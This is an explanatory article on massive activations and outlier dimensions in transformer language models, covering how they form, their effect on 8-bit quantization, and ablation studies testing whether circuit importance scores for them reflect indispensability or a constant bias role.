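# Massive activations and outlier dimensions: why a few components look important in almost every language-model circuit

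## What massive activations and outlier dimensions are, and how importance is scored

A large language model keeps a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Nearly all of these numbers are small. In LLaMA2-7B, Meta's 2023 open model with about seven billion parameters, a typical number has a magnitude of 0.2, while the largest exceeds 2,600. Researchers call these extremely large values massive activations. An outlier dimension is a position in the list where values are large at many tokens and in many layers.

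Massive activations and outlier dimensions matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by how its parts work. A common method is to score each part of a network for its importance to a task and call the high-scoring parts a circuit. Parts connected with massive activations and outlier dimensions often score high for tasks that have little to do with each other. Researchers disagree about whether they can learn anything about the tasks from these scores.

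### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind almost all current language models. It begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. In LLaMA2-7B that vector has 4,096 numbers. The model then has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (also called a feed-forward block), so 64 blocks in all. A block never overwrites the vector. It computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for block i as

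hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ))

where h is the token's vector and F is whatever the block computes. Unrolled over the depth of the network, this makes the vector a running sum: the original embedding plus the output of every block so far. That running sum is the residual stream. A residual dimension is one coordinate of it, and the index means the same slot everywhere, so dimension 1415 at layer 3 is the slot that becomes dimension 1415 at layer 30. Since blocks only add, a large number that one block puts into a slot stays there until another block adds its negative.

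RMSNorm is the rescaling step that stands in front of each block. For a vector x with d coordinates it computes

RMSNorm(x)ⱼ = gⱼ · xⱼ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

where gⱼ is a learned gain for each dimension and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One very large coordinate therefore affects all the others. Take a vector of 4,096 numbers in which two are 2,622 and 1,547 and the rest are 0.2. Its root mean square is about 47.6. Leaving the gains aside, RMSNorm turns the two big numbers into roughly 55 and 32.5, and turns each 0.2 into 0.004. Had the two big numbers been 0.2 like the rest, every coordinate would have come out as 1. The block thus receives a vector with two spikes and almost nothing else. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before it divides, but large values inflate its denominator in the same way.

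An attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, and each head multiplies a token's normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, divides each result by the square root of the head's width, and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by the softmax results. These weights are positive and sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token has nothing before it, so its whole weight always goes to itself. Many heads give a large share of their weight to one particular token, very often the first, whatever its content. Such a token is called an attention sink.

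The MLP block works on each token separately. In the Llama family it computes

MLP(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h))

where h is now the normalized vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The intermediate entries are the block's neurons. Each neuron forms two weighted sums of the input, passes one through SiLU, and multiplies the two. The product then scales that neuron's own column of W_down, and the block adds the scaled column to the residual stream. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a smaller model, has 2,048 residual dimensions and 8,192 neurons in every MLP block.

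### Outlier dimensions and the problem of 8-bit numbers

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, credit Timkey and van Schijndel with first observing, in 2021, that some dimensions in GPT-2 have extreme values. These dimensions became a practical problem a year later in quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

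Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, were trying to run large models with 8-bit integers. The simplest scheme divides every number in a matrix by the largest magnitude, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest magnitude is 60, each step is about 0.47 wide, and any number with a magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore erase much of the ordinary information in a matrix. The scheme increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, from 13.30 to 14.59 for a 6.7-billion-parameter model and from 12.45 to 19.08 for a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model, which had been better at full precision, became worse than the smaller one.

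When Dettmers and colleagues looked for the cause in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, they counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, and all of them lay in just six dimensions. Their remedy was to multiply those few dimensions in 16-bit precision and the remaining 99.9% of values in 8-bit, which brought the 13-billion-parameter model back to 12.45. (Deleting the dimensions, by contrast, did severe harm.)

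Their criterion for an outlier feature, the quantization literature's name for an outlier dimension, is that the dimension reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of tokens. They chose 6.0 because protecting values at least that large stopped the loss in perplexity. They set the two percentages so that the smallest model in the study, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier. They measured magnitudes at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first stage of the MLP, mostly after normalization had already shrunk them.

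### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured at a different place, the residual stream between layers, and found a different kind of outlier. (The lead author is Mingjie Sun; Shangwen Sun led the 2026 paper with Canziani.) An activation is massive, by their definition, if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state, meaning the residual stream of all tokens at one layer. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, write the test for a whole model as

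max|h| > 100 and max|h| ≥ 1000 · median|h|

Sun and colleagues call their definition "loose but broad", and some cases are borderline. They don't count the fifth-largest value they list for LLaMA2-7B, 156.9, which is well over 100 but only about 800 times the median. *SignRot* (2026), a quantization paper, uses a different criterion because Sun and colleagues' definition is not tied to the condition that produces the two-peaked distribution of values the paper addresses. The new criterion requires, among other things, that a token's largest value be at least half the peak for its layer.

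A massive activation is a single value at one token and one residual dimension, while an outlier dimension has large values at most tokens. Sun and colleagues checked whether the dimensions with massive activations are also outlier dimensions. They applied the criterion from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, counting a dimension only if it met the criterion on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, none of which had massive activations.

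That result follows partly from the 6% threshold. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, whereas massive activations in these models occur at one or two. A dimension that is enormous at two tokens and ordinary elsewhere cannot meet that threshold. The test does show that these dimensions are unremarkable at most tokens, but it covers only two models from one family and one sense of "outlier". Sun and colleagues note that dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, which has a massive activation, is one where other researchers had found an abnormally large weight in the model's normalization step. Anyone who identifies outlier dimensions by their weights would count it as an outlier too.

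Quantization research still makes this distinction, though the names vary. *DuQuant* (2024) separates "normal outliers", which appear at all tokens, from "massive outliers", which appear at only a few. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the terms channel-wise outliers and massive activations. *CodeQuant* (2026) uses the same terms for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. Newer models still have outlier dimensions. *OCGQuant* (2026) reports large values in the same few dimensions across tokens in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

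### Where massive activations sit

The following figures from Sun and colleagues show how abruptly the values fall off. Magnitudes are for one hidden state in each model.

| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions with massive activations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2622, 1547, 802, 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | Starting token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1264, 781, 51, 50.5 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | Starting token |
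| Mixtral-8x7B | 7100, 5296, 1015, 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | Starting token, delimiters, some short words |

The four values in LLaMA2-7B come from two dimensions at two tokens. At each token, the larger value is about 1.7 times the smaller. This fits a pattern that Sun, Canziani and colleagues report across models, in which the affected dimensions spike together and keep nearly the same proportions. If a text contains no period or newline, LLaMA2-7B has only the two massive activations at the starting token.

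Massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer, persist through the middle layers, and vanish near the end. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B they first appear at layer 2 of 32 and stay almost constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear at layer 4 of 40. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the values in LLaMA2-7B to single blocks. Block 4 of 64, the MLP of layer 2, adds the huge values. Block 62, the MLP of layer 31, adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the sum to the normal range. The blocks between them contribute amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller to those dimensions, so the huge values stay in the running sum until block 62 cancels them.

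As for tokens, Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, massive activations occur at the starting token only.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, they occur at the starting token and at the first period or newline.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they occur at the starting token, at delimiters, and at certain words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

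Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in the prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item of seven models in first position, and in each model more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there, including 31,887 of 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B. The same items seldom did so in later positions. Most of the exceptions in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text. They suggest that because a first token can attend only to itself, the attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt, and that this map moves very different tokens towards the input that triggers the MLP.

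Many tokenizers also insert a beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS token, before the text, though interpretability papers often use the term for whatever token comes first. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments without it. Adding it did not change where massive activations appeared in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral some moved onto the BOS token.

Owen and colleagues found exceptions to most of these patterns in a wider set of models. By the standard criterion, OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have them only when the BOS token is present. In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma-3 models, they occur at words such as "polished" and "cold", which carry meaning and are not delimiters. In several Gemma models, the values rise with depth, whereas in other models they plateau. In all the models that have massive activations, the values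 are few and stay in very few fixed dimensions.

### Circuits, ablations and attribution scores

To find out which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour, interpretability researchers start by choosing a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task as a set of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. In indirect object identification, a standard example, the model should continue "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". A convenient measure of success is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom".

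A component is any unit that an analysis scores, such as an attention head, a neuron, a residual dimension or a whole block. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes a circuit as the small mechanism the model actually uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a weaker, operational definition, a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and acknowledges that what counts as a circuit then depends on the method used to find it. Under either definition, researchers usually test a circuit by keeping it running on the prompt, replacing the activations outside it, and measuring how much of the performance remains.

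To find the components, researchers compare the prompt with a counterfactual prompt, which is changed as little as possible to give it a different correct answer. In the example, the correct completion of "After Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed the keys to" is "Tom". The two prompts share most of their words, so a component that behaves differently on them may track who handed over the keys.

Ablation tests a component by replacing its activation and watching the output. The methods differ in the replacement:

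- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of examples.
- Resample ablation uses the value that the component takes on another input, usually the counterfactual prompt.

Researchers can also add random noise, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists alongside zero and mean ablation, or learn the replacement constant, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* calls optimal ablation. In every case, the score is the change in the measure of success. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.5 when a head receives its counterfactual value, the head scores 2.5. Researchers also call the whole procedure activation patching, particularly when the replacement comes from another prompt.

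Ablating components one at a time is slow. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the cost, n prompts and k components require on the order of n times k runs of the model. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each on 100 prompts takes 102,400 runs, and testing each neuron takes vastly more. An attribution score is a cheaper estimate from the gradient. For a component with activation a on the prompt and a′ on the counterfactual prompt, and a measure of success m,

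attribution score = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the measure changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the two activations gives a linear estimate of how much a resample ablation would change the measure. One backward pass yields the gradients for all components. This method is called attribution patching. A refinement with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, so that the estimate depends less on the slope at a single point. Some methods avoid the approximation. ACDC, for example, is an automated search that works back from the output and removes connections one by one as long as the model's predictions barely change.

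### Four units that can carry the score

Such a ranking can score a massive activation as part of units of different sizes. The smallest is a single value, such as the one at the starting token in dimension 2533 after layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues ablated individual values in LLaMA2-7B and found that setting four of them to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. The next unit up is a whole residual dimension. Ablating it changes more values, since replacing dimension 2533 at every token also replaces the small, ordinary values it holds elsewhere.

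One can also score the neuron that produces the value, or the weights attached to it. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B to a small set of weights. They fed the model sequences of five random tokens and inspected the normalized input to the MLP block that generates the massive activations. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and values below 2 in all other dimensions, while no later token had a comparable value in dimension 894. The team then gave the block random vectors. It produced massive activations when a vector's largest entry was in dimension 894, but not when that entry was in dimension 0 or 1742.

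The weights explain this. For a large input in dimension 894, neuron 1417 supplies 99.98% of the squared weight in the formula for the block's output. That neuron's column in W_down has the same pattern as the massive activation, with nearly all its magnitude in a few dimensions. The neuron multiplies two sums that both grow with the input, so its output grows roughly with the input's square, and a moderate value of 8.8 leads to one in the hundreds. *DuQuant* and *SignRot*, both quantization papers, report the same event inside the block, as massive outliers among the neuron activations that enter W_down.

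The largest unit to score is a whole block, such as an MLP. Shi and colleagues find that in Qwen3-4B the massive activation arises in the MLP of layer 7 and that later layers only pass it on. A researcher who scores whole blocks would treat that MLP as a single component. Ablating it removes the massive activation along with everything the MLP's thousands of other neurons add.

Setting any of these units to zero removes the massive activation. A head, neuron or block elsewhere in the network may have a high score because it does something recognizable for the task, such as detecting that "Tom" has occurred twice. But the components described here have nearly the same value whether the prompt is about Anna and Tom or about arithmetic. Researchers have interpreted a high importance score for such a component in four ways: as a sign that it is an indispensable part of the network, a constant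 that the network uses as a bias term, a carrier of information about tokens and tasks, or a by-product of architecture and training.

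## The view that they are indispensable parts of the network

The most direct reading of a high importance score is that the component is important. If removing a handful of a model's values stops it from producing sensible text, while removing the same number at random has no such effect, then the model depends on that handful. The same components can correctly score high on unrelated tasks, just as a car needs its fuel pump on every journey.

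Nearly all the evidence comes from removal experiments. The earliest date from 2021 and used models much smaller than LLaMA2-7B.

### Forty-eight numbers in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, worked on BERT, a 2018 model from Google, and its relatives. These models read a whole passage at once and learn by filling in hidden words. Their layers end with LayerNorm, which computes

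y = γ ⊙ x̂ + β

from the normalized vector x̂, with a learned gain γⱼ and a learned bias βⱼ for each dimension j. Setting both to zero makes dimension j exactly zero in the layer's output, at every token.

The team looked for dimensions whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, and used looser thresholds for BERT-large and RoBERTa. In BERT-base, two of the 768 dimensions qualified, 308 and 381. Disabling both in all 12 layers means zeroing 48 numbers, less than 0.0001% of the model. As a control, the team zeroed the same number of other dimensions, chosen at random, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. The table shows the cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

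| Model | Numbers zeroed | Intact model | Random dimensions zeroed | Outlier dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| mBERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so it rose from about 10 to about 93 in BERT-base and from about 7 to about 2,600 in RoBERTa.

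Removing the outlier dimensions also hurt performance on practical tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and then zeroed dimensions 308 and 381. The score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points from 88.8, and the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell by 32.3 from 56.8. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points. The two outliers also affected the tasks differently. Zeroing 308 alone lowered the sentence-similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammaticality score by 2.2, while zeroing 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. This difference needs explaining if outlier dimensions all play the same background role.

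When the team zeroed the same two dimensions before fine-tuning, the scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. They had expected a strong recovery, because even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well. Still, the result shows that the two dimensions are indispensable only in a limited sense, since a finished set of weights depends on them but the network can learn to work without them through further training.

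Results outside the BERT family varied. Zeroing two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA, from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet, and from 3.1 to 4.4 in BART on a summarization task. In GPT-2, LayerNorm comes before each block, so the team had to zero weights in the MLP's output layer instead. Disabling one dimension this way raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, which the team attributed to GPT-2's larger size. Disabling six at once increased GPT-2's perplexity more than 300-fold.

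### Larger models and single weights

Dettmers and colleagues ran a similar test on their models with billions of parameters by setting the outlier dimensions to zero. These dimensions make up only about 0.1% of all input features, but removing them worsened perplexity by 600 to 1,000% and reduced the share of attention going to the most-attended token by more than 20%. Removing the same number of random dimensions worsened perplexity by about 0.1% and reduced the attention share by at most 0.3%.

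These random controls match the number of dimensions zeroed but not the size of their values, so a gap of several thousand times is not decisive. Zeroing a coordinate that holds 60 moves a vector much further than zeroing one that holds 0.2, and some contrast would therefore appear in any network with very unequal coordinates. One comparison by Kovaleva and colleagues partly addresses this. In BERT-base, they zeroed the 24 largest gains wherever these occurred, along with the matching biases, and the loss rose to 2.74. When they chose the 24 largest biases instead, it rose to 3.42. Zeroing the same number of parameters in dimensions 308 and 381 raised it much further, to 4.53. They concluded that the damage depends both on the size of the weights and on large weights being in the same position layer after layer.

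Yu and colleagues use "super weight" to mean a single scalar weight that a model cannot lose without serious damage, and they located such weights by looking for spikes in the activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the pruning test and confirmed that these weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but zeroing the largest weights, selected by magnitude alone, had no effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon depends on the activation outliers of each model family, and that Yu and colleagues tested a narrow range of architectures, mostly LLaMA models and OLMo. This fits the case that Mao and colleagues traced in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where one neuron supplies nearly all of the massive activation, so a weight on that path matters because of what it produces downstream.

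How much one dimension matters also depends on whether others share its role. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), its dimension 3848 is large at every position, up to five times as large as the next outlier, and removing it makes the model fall into repetitive loops whatever the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has no single dominant dimension, and removing its largest one caused only a minor drop in accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems.

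### What disappears along with the massive activation

Damage alone doesn't tell anyone what a component does. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, looked for specific effects inside the network. In LLaMA3 8B, the MLP of the first layer produces the massive activation at the BOS token. The team deleted what that MLP adds to the BOS token and changed nothing else, so the token's vector became

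x′ = x + Attn(x)

without the usual MLP term. They then tracked three quantities through the remaining layers.

The BOS token's vector normally grows to at least a hundred times the length of other tokens' vectors, but after the deletion it stayed within a factor of two of their length. The sink rate, which is the fraction of attention heads in a layer that give the BOS token at least 0.3 of their attention on average, fell to zero from its normal range of between 0.85 and 1.0.

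The third was the entropy of the hidden state. Stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix X and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With pⱼ as the share of σⱼ² in the sum of all squared singular values, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

It is near zero when almost everything lies along one direction. It drops to 0.02 bits in the intact model but stays at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the deletion.

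Of the two main effects, the loss of the sinks is the better evidence for importance, because the entropy result, unlike the sinks, follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A theorem in the same paper shows this. Let c be the squared length of the BOS vector divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others. Then the first direction's share p₁ is at least c/(c + 1). With 1,000 ordinary tokens of length 1 and a BOS token of length 1,000, c is 1,000 and p₁ is at least 0.999. One very long vector therefore forces the entropy down even if the other 1,000 are as varied as before, and shortening it must bring the entropy back up.

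Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also argue that models use the sinks to stop tokens from mixing too much, from roughly 20% to 85% of the network's depth. The BOS token's value vector is close to zero, so a head with nothing useful to move can attend to it and add almost nothing to the residual stream. If they are right, removing one massive activation takes this option away from most heads at once, which would explain why the damage is so large and affects every task.

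The causal result has limits. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build their massive activations in more than one stage, and the team had to delete every stage to eliminate the compression, since deleting one only partly reduced it. They also report exceptions in which the sinks persist even though the entropy recovers. Vector length, attention and entropy are all internal measures, so this experiment doesn't show how much worse the model's predictions became.

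### Resistance to small changes in the input

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different role for large activations. They study adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input that an algorithm selects to alter the network's output.

The argument starts from ReLU, a simple activation function that passes on a neuron's weighted sum when the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The neuron's boundary is the set of inputs for which the sum is exactly zero, and the distance of an input x from that boundary is

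|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where w holds the neuron's weights and b is its bias. Suppose that one coordinate of x is 100 and its weight is 0.1, so that it contributes 10 to the sum, while the other coordinates together contribute between −1 and 1. A small change to x can't make the sum negative, and the neuron stays on the same side of its boundary. If this holds for every neuron, the network behaves as a simple linear function around that input. The team counts how many boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood of the input and calls the count local complexity.

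They followed several kinds of network through training, from a small classifier of handwritten digits to the language model Pythia 1.4B. As large activations grew, local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. This correlation is weak evidence because many things change at once during training, so they also zeroed the largest activations in three trained networks. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four cut next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether right or wrong, fell from 59.4% to 2.0%, and local complexity rose from 11.7 to 43.1. Zeroing four random activations left accuracy at 63.7% and the share of unchanged predictions at 57.3%. Results for the other two networks, Pythia 160M and a small image model, changed in the same direction.

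These figures come from a modern removal experiment with a random control, and they support the view that these components are important. They are less convincing as proof that robustness is the components' purpose. A network that has lost more than half of its accuracy is badly damaged, and its predictions might become unstable for reasons unrelated to boundaries. Fahradyan and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof leaves out attention and normalization. With normalization before the neurons, a coordinate can't keep pushing the input further from the boundaries just by growing. Finally, the large values in their GPT and Pythia models occur at all tokens, so they are closer to outlier dimensions than to the massive activations of LLaMA2, and the team leaves open whether its account applies to the LLaMA2 family.

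### Large dimensions with little influence

If removal shows that some large components matter, it's tempting to treat size itself as a sign of importance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, give reasons not to. They were studying cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors u and v are. It is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension's contribution is simply

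uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, between one and five dimensions dominate the similarity measure, particularly in later layers. XLNet is the most extreme, with one dimension averaging 180 in the final layer while the others average about −0.08. In the two layers that Timkey and van Schijndel single out, one dimension accounts for over 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens.

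They then tested whether the model's predictions depend on the same dimensions. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted distribution over words changed, using KL divergence averaged over 10,000 predictions. In all four models, the dimensions that dominate similarity did not have a dominant effect on predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

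This seems to contradict *BERT Busters*, which zeroes the same kind of weights in many of the same models. The results probably differ because Timkey and van Schijndel altered one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues altered every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues altered only the first or only the last layer of BERT-base, neither change did much harm. The loss rose as they worked back from the last layer and altered more layers together. Outlier dimensions could therefore still be important if they have their effect in the middle of the network, since Timkey and van Schijndel measured near the end. Even so, Timkey and van Schijndel would be right that a dimension can be hundreds of times larger than its neighbours at some layer and have little influence on the output from there.

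### Models that tolerate the removal

Tests on more models challenge this view more seriously. Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, then run the rest of the computation. Seventeen of their models have massive activations when the BOS token is included, and these models fall into three groups according to how the zeroing changes perplexity on Wikipedia text.

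| Effect of zeroing | Models, with perplexity before and after |
|---|---|
| Rise of less than 12%, or none | GPT-2 (30.42, 30.57); Phi-2 (64.40, 64.30); OPT-6.7B (10.99, 10.99); Falcon-2-11B (4.91, 5.28); Gemma-2-9B (6.38, 7.09); Gemma-3-1B (9.79, 10.21); Gemma-3-12B (5.49, 5.52); Phi-4 (6.08, 6.23) |
| Rise of 10 to 25 times | Falcon-7B (10.89, 109.65); Gemma-2-2B (8.05, 101.73); Gemma-3-4B (6.88, 172.25) |
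| Collapse | LLaMA2-7B (5.13, 8,977); LLaMA-3.2-1B (9.07, 6,249); LLaMA-3.2-3B (7.26, 18,441); OLMo-7B (7.14, 15,550); Mistral-7B (4.99, 26 million); Gemma-7B (6.40, about 10²⁴) |

Setting the massive activations to zero barely changes perplexity on this text for almost half of the models. Some of these models do a little worse on books, where perplexity rises from 9.87 to 11.86 for Falcon-2-11B and from 16.56 to 21.01 for Gemma-3-1B, but none of them collapses. A model that guessed evenly among LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000, so Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B end up far worse than guessing. They assign almost no probability to the right words, so the zeros may push later layers toward wrong predictions as well as removing something those layers use.

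Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models the removal will damage. Size doesn't predict it, since Gemma-3-4B is badly damaged while the 1B and 12B versions are not. Most models without the gated MLP of the Llama family tolerate the removal, but Falcon-7B doesn't, and Phi-4 tolerates it despite having one. The team describes a weak pattern in which damage tends to be worse when the massive activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay level and then drop sharply at the end, as in LLaMA2-7B. Gemma-7B is an exception to this pattern.

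Defenders of the importance view can answer that zeroing massive activations at one layer may not be enough to remove them. Owen and colleagues report that these activations accumulate over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT and rise in several steps in Falcon-2-11B, all of which are among the tolerant models. Later blocks might therefore rebuild what the intervention removed. Similarly, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that deleting one stage in Pythia 410M or Qwen2 7B had only a partial effect. Owen and colleagues state that their intervention effectively eliminated the massive activations, so this defense depends on whether the large values return in later layers of the tolerant models. If they don't, those models can process ordinary text without them.

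The claim would then have to be limited to particular trained models, such as LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and for those it is hard to dispute. It is consistent with the finding that replacing the values with their averages is harmless, because a part can be constant and still be necessary. But it doesn't connect the values to the task, although in BERT dimensions 308 and 381 did matter to different degrees for different tasks. If LLaMA2-7B needs a value of about 2,600 at its first token both to finish the sentence about Anna and Tom and to add two numbers, a high score for that value is accurate in both cases but doesn't explain how the model reached either answer.

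## The view that they are constants used as bias terms

If replacing a value with its average does no harm, the model depends at most on the value being there, not on how it varies from one text to another. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded from this that massive activations act as bias terms. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the bias is the vector b, which training fixes and which stays the same for every input x. On their account, the network computes nearly the same massive activation every time and uses it as a bias, although it doesn't store it as a parameter.

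Massive activations appear both in the Llama models, which have no stored biases in their attention and MLP blocks, and in GPT-2, which has them. A lack of stored biases therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the bias view also has to explain what such a constant provides that an ordinary bias parameter doesn't.

### Setting the values to zero and to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues first measured how constant the values are. They ran two models on 100 sequences and recorded the two largest activations, along with three others chosen by average magnitude. The numbers after ± are the spread across sequences.

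| Rank by magnitude | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2556.8 ± 141.0 | −1277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The massive activations vary by about 5.5% of their size in the smaller model and about 1% in the larger, while the median activation varies by more than its own average. The massive activations are constant only in proportion to their size, since a spread of 141 is some 700 times the magnitude of a typical activation. The two massive values in LLaMA2-7B also have the same relative spread, as they would if they rose and fell together.

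The team then changed the massive activations once, in the hidden state where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They computed the averages on 100 sequences from RedPajama, a public training corpus. The table shows perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tests, where random guessing would score about 40%.

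| Model and intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5729 | 5526 | 4759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

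Zeroing the massive activations makes the model useless, whether the measured perplexity is infinite or finite. The infinite values probably reflect numerical overflow, because Owen and colleagues got finite perplexities when they zeroed the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B.

Setting an equal number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages is a more informative control, because it typically shifts the largest value by about 141, far more than zeroing an ordinary activation does, and the model still performs as before. Sizeable changes to these values therefore don't hurt performance as long as the values stay large.

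Owen and colleagues tested substituting the averages on many more models. They say the original experiment took the positions of the massive activations from one short sentence. They instead located all the massive activations in 100 samples and computed separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, where the values have a very different scale. With the BOS token present, substituting these averages left perplexity on WikiText unchanged to two decimal places in all fourteen affected models outside the Gemma-3 family. These include Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which zeroing had made far worse than guessing.

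For the models that also work with these values set to zero, such as GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, this result adds little, since almost any replacement would have worked. The Gemma-3 results also show that the values are not equally constant everywhere. Without the BOS token, setting them to their averages raised perplexity on WikiText from 8.47 to 9.00 in the 4B version and from 14.35 to 14.91 in the 12B version. Setting them to zero in the 12B version raised it to 15.87, so using the averages avoided only about two thirds of that increase.

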